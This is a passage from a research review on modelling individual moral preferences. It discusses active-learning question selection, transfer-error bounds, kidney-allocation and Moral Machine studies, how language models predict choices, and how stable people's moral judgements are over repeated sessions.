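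The search depends on every answer being correct, because one mistake discards the half of the range that contains the true weight. Ge and colleagues deal with mistakes by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. That works for random errors, but a person may recognise the question and repeat their first answer. The researcher must also be able to construct whatever pair the search requires, which is hard when the cases are written text. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) also assumes error-free answers, though it describes earlier methods that tolerate a limited number of inconsistent ones.

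In practice, researchers often pick each question from a pool of candidates. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, test this kind of *active learning* with the following steps:

1. Fit a model to the answers given so far.
2. Generate 1,000 random pairs as possible next questions.
3. Score each pair by how informative the answer is likely to be.
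4. Ask the question with the best score, record the answer and start again.

They compare two ways of scoring. The simpler one picks the pair whose predicted difference in utility is closest to zero. The other, a Bayesian rule, keeps track of all the weights that are still plausible and picks the pair with the largest expected gain in information:

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction under each set of weights)

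Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is one bit when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1.

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible. For one pair of patients, the first set gives A a probability of 0.9 and the second gives A 0.1. The average is 0.5, and the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For another pair, both sets give A exactly 0.5. The gain is zero, because the answer wouldn't help show which set is right. If the fitted model lies midway between the two sets, it predicts a tie for both pairs, so the simpler rule rates them as equally useful to ask about, even though only the first would be informative.

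### When the person breaks the assumptions

Keswani and colleagues simulated people with random weights on 3 to 15 features, asked each person 5 to 50 questions, and tested the fitted linear model on 1,000 new pairs. When preferences were stable, linear and free of noise, choosing questions by either scoring rule worked better than choosing them at random. They then relaxed these assumptions one at a time.

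**Changing preferences.** Some simulated people changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. A person might start to use only the most important feature, as someone who was tired would, or switch to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian rule usually overtook random questions again within 10 to 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both rules often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, for the rest of the session. The early answers reflected weights the person no longer held, but they still influenced the choice of new questions. Smaller changes did less harm, and both rules recovered well when people narrowed their attention to their four most important features.

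The researchers also tested a model of the wrong form by fitting a weighted sum to the answers of simulated people who followed if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 regardless of exact age. With few features, active learning did no better than random questions, and with many it did only slightly better after 30 questions. Its advantage was clearer when the model left out only a few interactions between features, such as children counting for more when the patient is young. When people relied on features missing from the model, accuracy dropped for all methods and active learning's advantage shrank.

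**Noisy answers.** Keswani and colleagues simulated noise in two ways. In one, they added a random amount to the difference in utility before each choice, which mostly affects close decisions. The Bayesian rule beat random questions even when this noise was large. In the other, the simulated person's weights varied slightly from question to question, and neither rule had an advantage at most noise levels. The amounts of noise were not comparable, so these results don't show that unsteady weights are worse than careless answers. If the features enter the utility on their scale of 1 to 10, weight noise disturbs the difference in utility about four times as much as answer noise at the same setting.

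Active learning is therefore a reasonable default when the model is roughly right and the person's views are settled. If a researcher expects those views to shift, Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving older answers less weight. All of this evidence comes from simulated people. How often these problems arise with real people depends on how stable their answers are.

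### When two features always coincide

In all of these results, the new cases resemble the answered ones. Suppose instead that in every kidney case a person has answered, the younger patient gains five more life-years than the older one for each decade between their ages. Younger patients do tend to gain more years from a transplant, though not at a fixed rate.

One set of weights gives 0.2 to each life-year and nothing to youth, while another gives 1.0 to each decade of youth and nothing to life-years. If patient A is a decade younger than B and would gain five more years, A scores 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 higher under the first set and 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 higher under the second. The two sets give the same result on every answered case, however many there are. So does a third set, which gives 2.0 to each decade of youth and subtracts 0.2 for each life-year.

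Youth and life-years gained then favour different patients. A 30-year-old with a second illness would gain five years, and a healthy 60-year-old would gain 15. The life-years weights favour the older patient by 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, so the model predicts a probability of 0.12 that the person picks the 30-year-old. The youth weights favour the younger patient by 3 × 1.0 = 3.0, which gives a probability of 0.95. Held-out accuracy on the original kind of case would not reveal this difference.

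A penalty on large weights will select one set of weights, but for reasons unrelated to the person. The usual penalty, the sum of the squared weights, favours the smallest weights that fit the person's answers, and their size depends on the units of measurement. If the researcher measures life-years singly, almost all the weight goes to life-years, and the model gives the 30-year-old a probability of 0.14. If the researcher measures them in blocks of five, the weight splits evenly between the two features and the probability is 0.62, so the predicted choice changes.

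Other people's answers help only if some of those people judged cases in which the younger person did not stand to gain more years of life. Asking this person about such a case is better. The Bayesian rule above would tend to pick one if it were among the candidates, because the plausible weights give different predictions for it. But a researcher who has only kidney cases can't always foresee which features that occur together in those cases will occur separately in a lifeboat, and some features, such as the helmsman's promise, may not appear in kidney cases.

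### A limit on error in a new family

A result from machine learning theory puts these difficulties into one formula. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study models that learn from one source of cases and make predictions about another. For any model in a given class, such as all weighted sums of certain features,

error on the new family ≤ error on the old family + distance between the families + λ

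A researcher can estimate the *error on the old family* from held-out accuracy, and it usually falls as the person answers more.

Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the old cases and some share of the new cases. The *distance between the families* is the largest gap between these two shares for any pair of models. The youth model and the life-years model never disagree on the answered kidney cases, so if they disagree on 40% of the lifeboat cases, the distance is at least 0.40. Estimating the distance requires descriptions of the new cases but no answers to them.

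The last term, *λ*, is the error of the best single model for both families:

λ = the smallest possible value of (error on the old family + error on the new family), using one model for both

λ, the lowest total error a single model can have across the two settings, is large if the person applies different values in each. Suppose someone counts only life-years when allocating kidneys but always saves the younger person in lifeboat cases. If both settings have the same mix of ages and life-years, the distance between them is zero. But if the two principles conflict in 40% of cases, any single model must be wrong about each conflicting case in one setting or the other, so λ is 0.40. A model that predicts every kidney choice correctly will be wrong about 40% of the lifeboat choices.

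Coinciding features can also produce an error of 40%, but better-chosen kidney cases would correct it if the person cares about life-years everywhere and the researcher has fitted the youth model by mistake. If the person's values change at sea, no kidney case can correct the model. *λ* is also the only term that nobody can estimate without answers from the new family. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume it is small and warns against ignoring it. The assumption is especially doubtful for value judgements, and only studies that put both kinds of case to the same people can check it.

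A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem. If every feature had one weight for kidney cases and another for lifeboat cases, a single model could fit both sets of values, and λ would be small. But two such models can agree on every kidney case and disagree on every lifeboat case, so the distance rises to its maximum of 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Predicting lifeboat choices from kidney choices therefore requires assuming some connection between the two.

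Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related upper limit on error in the new family. It is the sum of four terms: the lowest error any model in the class could reach there, the error added by learning from a finite sample, a penalty for answering cases with the same description differently in the two families, and a penalty for differences in the mix of cases. Only the finite-sample term shrinks as the person answers more questions about the old family.

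Like the limit of Barreto and colleagues, these are worst-case results and can be very loose. Suppose a person gives an inconsistent answer 10% of the time in both families, and one model otherwise predicts both perfectly. In the formula of Ben-David and colleagues, the error on the old family is 0.10 and λ is 0.20, so even if the distance is zero, the limit on the new family's error is 30%, while the model's actual error there is 10%. Transfer may therefore succeed even when the limit is too large to guarantee it.

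When a few answers from the new family are available, Ben-David and colleagues choose the model that minimises a weighted average of its errors on the old and new answers. The best weighting depends on how many answers come from each family and how far apart the families are. The old answers should count for a lot when the families are close, but even a small set of new answers should count for more when they are far apart. For the person who might value either youth or life-years, a useful first question would be about a lifeboat where the younger swimmer has fewer years left to live.

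## Experiments on moral choices within one family of dilemmas

An early test on real people used driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that collected visitors' judgements. Each visitor judged 13 dilemmas, built at random from 20 characters, such as an old man or a doctor, and circumstances such as a red light for the pedestrians. By October 2017, more than three million people had given over 30 million answers. Kim and colleagues randomly chose 10,000 visitors who had finished a session and kept their first 13 answers. They used eight answers for fitting and five for testing, with samples of 4 to 128 visitors at a time.

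Because the dilemmas were random, few visitors judged the same one, so a predictor that copies the majority answer would have had little to copy. The nearest thing to a population baseline is a model with one set of weights for everyone. Kim and colleagues used two of these among their three benchmarks:

| Model | Whose weights | What the weights apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | One set for everyone | 24 characters and circumstances |
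| Benchmark 2 | One set for everyone | 18 abstract features |
| Benchmark 3 | A separate set for each visitor | 18 abstract features |
| Hierarchical model | A separate set for each visitor, tied to a group | 18 abstract features |

Benchmark 2 improved on benchmark 1. With shared features, an answer about an old man is also evidence about an old woman, so each answer helps predict more choices.

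The gap between benchmark 2 and the hierarchical model matters most for predicting individuals. Both models use the same features and learn from the same visitors, so the hierarchical model's gain comes from giving each visitor their own weights. Eight answers were evidently enough to learn something about a person, provided the model could shrink its estimates towards the group.

The hierarchical model also beat benchmark 3, which used the same eight answers from each visitor but no one else's answers. The gap between them measures how much other people's answers improved the predictions. Benchmark 3 lacked both the group average and the correlations between weights, so the gap doesn't show how much each contributed.

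Kim and colleagues plotted the accuracies as curves but did not give the numbers in the text. The experiment is better evidence for the ranking of the models than for the size of the differences between them. A sample of 128 visitors provides only 640 test answers, so an accuracy estimated from it is precise only to within three or four percentage points.

They also compared the model's certainty with how long people took to answer, which they had not used to fit the model. They measured certainty as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Across 22,451 answers from 1,727 American visitors, people answered faster when certainty was higher. This supports the weighted sum as an account of what makes a dilemma hard, but it is weak evidence about individuals because some dilemmas are easy for nearly everyone.

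### Rules of thumb in kidney choices

Several later studies use kidney allocation, where a few features describe each patient. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Kremer and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2023) trains standard classifiers on an online survey about pairs of kidney patients. An individual model predicts one participant's preferences, and a group model combines everyone's. A third model extends the group model to examine whether preferences stay stable over time. Fitting individual and group models to the same kind of data is useful because the group model can serve as a population baseline for the individual one.

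In Keswani and colleagues' interviews, half the participants used cut-offs or other nonlinear scales, and some simply counted how many features favoured each patient. One participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human".

Cousins and colleagues responded with what they call cognitively faithful models, which are meant to follow the steps of a person's own reasoning as well as predict the outcome. The models work in two stages. First, an *editing function* for each feature turns its raw value into a score. For someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, the function gives 0 for none and the same positive score for one, two or four. Second, the model adds up the scores and compares the two patients:

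P(A over B) = σ(h₁(A₁) + … + hₙ(Aₙ) − h₁(B₁) − … − hₙ(Bₙ))

Here A₁ is patient A's value on the first feature, h₁ is the editing function for that feature, and σ is the logistic function of the basic model. If every editing function only multiplies its feature's value by a weight, the formula reduces to the weighted sum.

Suppose patient A has four children and would gain 5 years of life, while patient B has one child and would gain 10. With weights of 0.5 per child and 0.2 per year, A's weighted sum is 3.0 and B's is 2.5, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.62. Now suppose the person instead gives 1.0 for having any children, regardless of how many, and still gives 0.2 per year. A then scores 2.0 and B scores 3.0, and the probability of choosing A drops to 0.27.

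An editing function can also depend on a second feature, as it did for the participant who counted life-years only when a patient had no dependents. Cousins and colleagues allowed one such conditioning feature in the real data. They also required each function to keep rising or keep falling, so the functions could not describe a person who favours patients with two dependents over patients with one or three.

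The form of the model follows from assumptions about choices rather than from a theory of the mind. Cousins and colleagues assume that:

- swapping the order of the two patients makes no difference to who gets the kidney;
- the probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of A over B and B over C;
- the effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

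In the basic model, for example, if the person picks A over B with probability 0.73, and B over C with the same probability, each utility difference is 1.0. The difference between A and C is then 2.0, so the person picks A over C with probability 0.88. Together with two technical conditions, these assumptions imply that the person's choices depend on a sum of separately edited features. The weighted sum further requires each feature to count in proportion to its value, an assumption that half of the interviewees violated. Real people also sometimes violate the first two assumptions, which Cousins and colleagues present as a description of ideal judgement.

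The test data included choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected for 2024 research on moral stability, with 15 participants in one study and 40 in another. The data also included 1,000 choices from each of five simulated decision-makers, which followed rules from the interviews. One simulated decision-maker gave a patient a point for the larger gain in life-years, a point for having any dependents and a point for more than six years on the waiting list, then added random noise to the difference between the two patients' scores. The table gives average held-out accuracy for the two-stage model and five of its ten competitors, each fitted to one person at a time.

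| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

Like the two-stage model, the additive model gives each feature its own curve, but its curves can bend in any direction. It did worse than the weighted sum on real people, probably because it was too flexible to fit reliably to one participant's answers.

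The weighted sum scored only four points below the two-stage model even for the simulated decision-makers, whose rules it could not represent. A linear function and a step function of a feature usually rank two patients the same way, because both favour the patient with more of that feature.

The form of the model matters more for values outside the range of the answered cases. If a participant has judged only patients with up to two dependents, a line and a step fit the answers about equally well. If the participant must then choose between a patient with six dependents and a patient with one, a line with a weight of 0.5 per dependent gives a probability of 0.92 of choosing the patient with six, while a step gives 0.5 because it treats the two patients alike. Cousins and colleagues argue for similar reasons that faithful models are easier to trust on other decisions, but they tested only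 cases like those used to fit the models.

The 90% figure also lacks a population baseline, because every competing model learned from the same participant's answers. Some of the cases were easy. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) reused scenarios from Boerstler and colleagues in *Who Gets the Kidney?* and found that over 90% of people typically agreed when one patient was better on every feature. A model can predict such choices without any information specific to the participant.

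### Twenty examples in a prompt

Instead of fitting a model to a person's past choices, a researcher can put those choices into a language model's prompt and ask it to continue as that person would. This method is known as *few-shot prompting*. Dickerson and colleagues tried it on data from a 2021 study by McElfresh and colleagues, in which 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of kidney patients who varied in age, drinking and number of dependents. Dickerson and colleagues gave the language models 20 of a person's decisions and had them predict the other 20. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the 20 decisions in the prompt.

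| Model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

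Four language models improved and four got worse, and their average accuracy stayed between 58% and 59%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more than two points. The neural network was 18 points more accurate than the best language model, so 20 decisions contained much usable information.

A separate experiment in the same work helps to show how much of that information was personal. Dickerson and colleagues pooled the first 30 decisions from each of the 132 people, trained models on these 3,960 decisions without identifying who made each one, and tested the models on everyone's last ten. The pooled models' accuracy, which serves as a population baseline, was 76.6% for the neural network and 77.6% for the decision tree.

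The personal neural network therefore beat its pooled counterpart by about six points, using 20 answers rather than nearly 4,000. The personal decision tree did not beat its pooled counterpart. The two experiments used different test decisions, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that most of the 82.4% comes from preferences that people share. Dickerson and colleagues did not include a hierarchical model, which would combine a person's own answers with other people's.

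The language models with examples fell well short even of the population baseline, so they misjudged what people in general would choose, as well as missing what was distinctive about each person. In another experiment, GPT-4o put light drinking ahead of youth, while 289 human participants as a group did the reverse. Training corrected much of this. Qwen-3-14B, a fairly small open model, went from 58.0% to 76.7% after Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned it on the pooled decisions. Language models of this generation could evidently learn the pattern from thousands of examples in training but seldom from 20 in a prompt.

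In a second version of the task, people could also choose to flip a coin. Accuracy was lower for every model, but the personal models had a larger advantage over the pooled ones than in the first version: 76.1% against 66.6% for the neural network, and 71.1% against 64.4% for the decision tree. A plausible explanation is that people differ a lot in how readily they flip a coin, and a pooled model can't account for those differences. The trained language models learned to predict coin flips, but more than 60% of the flips they predicted were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three quarters of the cases in which the person did flip.

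Barreto and colleagues got a similar result with two of the eight language models in the table, so the failure was not limited to kidney cases. But all eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the failure is poor evidence about current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the newest of the eight, made the largest gain, but one model does not establish a trend, and DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length before answering, gained only one point.

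### Finding and naming what matters

The kidney experiments hand the model a short list of features. In most written dilemmas nobody has drawn up such a list, and Wojtowicz and colleagues built a procedure to produce one automatically. It uses two language models: the encoder that turns each option into 4,096 numbers, and Qwen3-32B, which reads and writes ordinary text. The steps are:

1. Draw 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
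2. Ask Qwen3-32B for five reasons to prefer each option in a pair, which gives about 1,000 reasons.
3. Ask it to merge the reasons into themes and the themes into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. "Privacy", for example, runs from public exposure to keeping personal matters private.
4. Ask it which of two options is higher on each dimension, for about 30 pairs per option. Put each question in both orders and discard inconsistent verdicts. A Bradley-Terry fit then turns the verdicts into a score for every option.
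5. Find the weighted sum of the encoder's 4,096 numbers that best reproduces those scores.

The last step gives each dimension a direction in the encoder's space, so any new option can be scored on a dimension such as privacy without querying Qwen3-32B again. The model then fits one weight per dimension to a participant's choices. In the moral study, the dimensions included moral integrity, social harmony, efficiency and financial prudence.

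Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited 450 people for the moral study and 449 for a parallel study of films. Each person made 20 choices. In the moral study, participants read everyday dilemmas from a single collection and picked the action that was "more ethical or understandable". These dilemmas vary more in subject than those in the kidney studies, so predicting a left-out choice is a somewhat broader test, though still within one collection.

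A third of the participants only made choices. After each choice, the others also saw three statements about what it seemed to reveal, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could confirm or remove each statement, while the other could move it along a five-step scale from "downplay" to "prioritize". Suppose someone keeps a friend's secret out of loyalty, but the program infers that this person values privacy. Removing that statement keeps the program from attributing the choice entirely to privacy.

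The fit then minimises

(misfit to the choices) + (λ/2) × ‖w‖² + (μ/2) × ‖w − w̄‖²

Here w is the list of ten weights, and w̄ is the profile built from the statements the participant confirmed or changed. The misfit is the sum of negative logarithms used in the basic model. The λ term pulls the weights towards zero, as usual. The μ term pulls them towards that profile, much as a hierarchical model pulls them towards the group average.

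| Gain in held-out accuracy (percentage points) | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions, compared with ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing statements, compared with named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Re-rating statements, compared with named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Each row comes from a different group of about 150 people per study, so the gains can't simply be added. All of the gains except the −0.7 are statistically distinguishable from zero.

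The 8.1-point gain is over a weak baseline, random directions in the encoder's space. These directions mix together everything about the text, and their accuracy hardly improved as participants made more choices. Principal components analysis is a stronger baseline. This standard method finds the ten directions in which the options vary most, without needing a language model to name them. The named dimensions did better than these on moral dilemmas and about equally well on films, so for films the names made the model easier to read but no more accurate. None of the comparison models predicted from other participants' choices, so the study doesn't show whether the personal weights beat a population baseline.

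To get a rough idea of the accuracy to expect, Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated participants who cared strongly about two or three of the ten dimensions and made somewhat noisy choices. After 20 choices, the model correctly predicted 59% of left-out moral choices with the named dimensions and 52% with random ones. Even when the dimensions are exactly right, 20 choices between complicated texts reveal much less about a person than 20 choices between kidney patients who differ in three features.

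The benefit of corrections depends heavily on the settings. For the gains in the table, Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the values of λ and μ after the experiment, using participants other than those they tested. During the experiment, they had used a stronger pull towards the participants' statements. With those original settings, confirming or removing statements added only 1.8 points on moral dilemmas, and re-rating them added 1.1, which could be chance. Corrections helped most after the first few choices, and by the end of the session, predictions from the choices alone were nearly as good as those that also used corrections. For a new subject area, Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people to set μ.

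Participants also compared two summaries of their preferences, one from the model with corrections and one from the model without. They preferred the corrected summary in both studies, and about twice as strongly for films. Participants who confirmed or removed statements about films gave an average rating of 1.07 on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour the corrected summary. They also rated the corrected model's prediction as more accurate for a pair of films chosen, where possible, so that the two models disagreed. But across their 20 choices, the corrected model was no more accurate than the other.

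Neither kind of correction measurably improved predictions about films with the settings that produced the summaries participants saw. Participants had just edited the statements behind the corrected summary, so they may have preferred it because they recognised their own edits. A person's approval of a preference profile is therefore no substitute for testing it on choices the model has not seen.

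## Repeated-question studies of how far people agree with themselves

Cousins and colleagues' models predicted about 90% of held-out kidney choices. The room for improvement depends on how consistently people answer.

### The cap on accuracy

Suppose a person answers the same two-option case many times, each time independently, and gives their usual answer with probability q, which is at least 0.5. A model that predicts the usual answer is right with probability q, and one that predicts the other answer is right with probability 1 − q, which is never higher. The best possible accuracy is therefore q on this case and the average of q over many cases.

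Researchers can't observe q directly. With two sittings they can measure *test-retest agreement*, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Two answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the other one:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If a person gives their usual answer with probability q = 0.9, their first answer matches their second 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). The best predictor always gives the usual answer, so it matches the second answer 90% of the time. The first answer does worse because it sometimes differs from the usual one.

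*Normalised accuracy* is a model's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest agreement. The best possible score can exceed 1.0, even though 1.0 looks like the maximum. In this example, a model that is right 82% of the time scores 1.0 but is eight points below the 90% cap. A perfect predictor would score 0.90/0.82, or 1.10. If q were 0.75, agreement would be 62.5% and a perfect predictor would score 1.20.

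Average agreement doesn't fix the cap exactly. Solving the formula for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

so agreement of 82% implies a cap of 90% if the person is equally consistent on every case. But a person who never wavers on 64% of cases and tosses a coin on the rest also has an average agreement of 82%, and the cap for that person is 82% too. Any other mixture gives a cap between these two figures. Normalised accuracy is therefore correct only if every case is either completely settled or a coin toss. Asking each question more than twice narrows the range, because it shows which cases people waver on.

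Rating scales have the same problem. If someone is equally likely to rate a case 3, 4 or 5, a model that predicts 4 is off by 0.67 on average, while two of the person's own ratings differ by 0.89. For correlations, the highest value a predictor can reach is the square root of the test-retest correlation, a standard result that *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies to ratings of how safe streets look. If the test-retest correlation is 0.66, a perfect predictor can reach 0.81.

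Normalised accuracy also doesn't show whether a method predicts better than the population average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites normalised scores of 86% and about 88% for digital twins. But *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that, on the data behind the 88% figure, predicting each question's average answer for everyone scores 92.6%.

The derivation assumes independent answers, but people who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more consistent than they are. If a mood shifts all of a person's answers for a day, a model fitted and tested on that day's answers can learn that shift, and its accuracy can exceed a cap calculated across days.

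### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). The analysis covers 288 people who rated the dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, including 241 who rated them a third time after a similar gap. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two sittings to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

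Between the first and second sittings, 49% of ratings changed, by about two points on average. Fourteen per cent crossed the midpoint, meaning the person switched from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. This share ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas. The ratings that crossed moved by an average of 3.6 points, over half the length of the scale, so most of these switches were more than small shifts around neutral. The crossings were spread across many participants. While 46% never crossed the midpoint, 33% did so on one dilemma and only about 5% on three or more.

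Participants who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first two sittings had about five times the odds of crossing it again before the third, compared with those who had not. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, their new ratings should have lasted. Random lapses around a settled view would produce this pattern. For example, someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will switch answers half the time after a previous switch, usually by returning to the usual answer, but only 11% of the time after giving the same answer twice.

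Participants' own accounts also suggest that most of the changes were neither lasting nor reasoned. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for only 19% of the crossings between the first two sittings. These self-reports are imperfect evidence, since some people who reported a change of mind had not changed any rating.

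Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also conclude that a person's overall pattern across dilemmas is steadier than any single answer, because passing influences average out. If so, that would help preference models, which estimate weights from many answers at once. But the experiment gives little direct support for this conclusion. Its overall test-retest correlation of 0.66 averages six correlations, each for a single dilemma, so it doesn't measure how steady anyone's overall pattern is. In an earlier experiment by Helzer and colleagues, the test-retest correlation for people's average answers across five dilemmas was also 0.66. That experiment used yes-or-no answers and different participants, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but together they don't show that patterns are steadier than single answers.

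### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Asking a question in two sessions can show that a person's answer changed, but not which answer they usually give. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected up to ten sessions from each person over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the order of patients and features varied. The analysis covers people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

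The researchers measured *response stability*, the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match that person's majority answer. This estimates q, not test-retest agreement. The estimate is slightly too high because the majority answer comes from the same data. Someone who answered a case ten times by tossing a coin would average about 62% stability, not 50%.

In each study, stability was at least 99% on the three cases where nearly everyone chose the same patient. In Study Two, it was 86% to 88% on the three cases that divided participants. Only five of the 52 people in that study were perfectly stable on all six repeated cases.

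Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this inconsistency. In the divisive cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. In Study Two they also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Their answers varied most when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. These close cases are also the most informative about a person's weights, so active learning tends to select the questions people answer least consistently.

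Stability across all the repeated cases averaged 96% in Study One and 93% in Study Two. Cousins and colleagues predicted choices from these experiments with 90% accuracy, which is only three to six points below the cap if the other cases were about as hard. But the repeated cases may not be typical, since the researchers chose half of them to be easy.

Boerstler and colleagues also used the cases that weren't repeated. They fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the choice in every possible pair of patients. They then counted how often models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction. For comparison, they fitted one model per person, using all of that person's sessions, and counted how often different people's models made the same prediction. They also simulated a person who always followed a fixed rule. In Study One, this simulated person chose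 the patient with more dependents and broke ties by drinking, then crimes, then life gained. The table shows average agreement between random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | Answers behind each model | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of one person | About 60 | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | About 300 to 600 | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Different sessions of the simulated person | About 60 | 88.3% | 88.6% |

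These figures understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The gap is only about six points, which Boerstler and colleagues call surprising, but the model of each session was fitted to 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to several hundred. A model fitted to fewer answers contains more random error, which lowers the agreement between one person's sessions. Even for a perfectly consistent simulated person, models of different sessions disagreed on about 12% of pairs, so the small samples could account for well over half of the 19% disagreement within real people. Comparing different people using models fitted to one session each would have been a fairer test, and would probably have widened the gap.

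Boerstler and colleagues take the difference between real people and the simulated person as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The difference is evidence of inconsistency, but not necessarily of changing weights. A person with fixed weights who slipped on one answer in ten would also produce session models that agree less than those of the simulated person. A better comparison would be a simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic rate of slips.

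### Unstable answers and unstable models

A larger experiment in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) measures these two kinds of instability separately. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, each with 60 comparisons between kidney patients who differed in eight features. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, so the 404 may be more conscientious than most.

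Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when each patient was better on several features. These rates imply that predictions of a participant's answers can be at most 80% to 94% accurate on the repeated cases. A person who gives their usual answer 80% of the time (q = 0.8) gives different answers at two sittings 32% of the time.

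*Response instability* means giving different answers to the same case. *Model instability* means that models fitted to different sessions make different predictions. To measure model instability, Keswani and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each session and compared the sessions' predictions on 10,000 random pairs, with a correction for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

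If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.70.

A person whose weights are fixed may still give different answers to the same case when two patients are nearly tied. The weights can also change without changing the answer. Suppose the weight a person gives to a dependent child falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If one patient has more children and would also gain more life-years, the person still picks that patient, so repeating this case would not reveal the change.

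Splitting participants at the median on each measure gave four groups. Most people were either stable on both (147) or unstable on both (153). Another 49 had stable answers and unstable models, and 55 had the reverse. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, whether or not their models were stable. Keswani and colleagues report that people who were unstable on both measures greatly changed how much importance they gave each feature.

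That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the cumulative measure of change adds up squared differences between sessions and so can only grow with time, even if the differences are all fitting errors. The two kinds of instability are also hard to separate, since models fitted to someone's erratic answers will vary between sessions too. Models fitted to sessions further apart did agree less, which is a more direct sign of changing preferences, but the correlation between time apart and agreement was only −0.12.

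Keswani and colleagues fitted a small neural network to 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the best achievable accuracy is lower for people who answer inconsistently, and part may arise because their answers are also harder to learn from. A version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, made more errors than the personal models in all four stability groups. Personal models were therefore still worthwhile for the least stable people, although GPT-2 is a weak population baseline.

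The researchers checked whether predictions go out of date by fitting a model to one session and testing it on later ones. In the least stable group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since fitting for models fitted to the first, third or fourth session. The trend just missed significance for models fitted to the second.

The error of a model fitted to the first session rose only modestly over the next four sessions, by about four points for the least stable group and two points for the most stable, according to a regression in the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). In the same regression, the two groups' errors already differed by about ten points at the start of the later sessions. Over a span of days, changing preferences therefore explain only a small part of why some people are hard to predict. The sessions spanned two weeks at most, and preferences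 could change much more over months or years.

### Which answer to predict

Suppose a person has judged the same case three times and answered A, A and B. If B was a lapse, a model should predict A, but if the person has changed their mind, it should predict B. When a person's usual answer stays the same and they give it 90% of the time, predicting the majority of their three past answers is right 88% of the time, compared with 82% for repeating the latest one. But if they have changed their mind for good, the majority will usually be their old view.

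Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that most changes in people's answers didn't last, which favours forecasting with the answer a person gives most often over a week or two. If a system will act on the forecast, someone must also decide which of the person's views should count.
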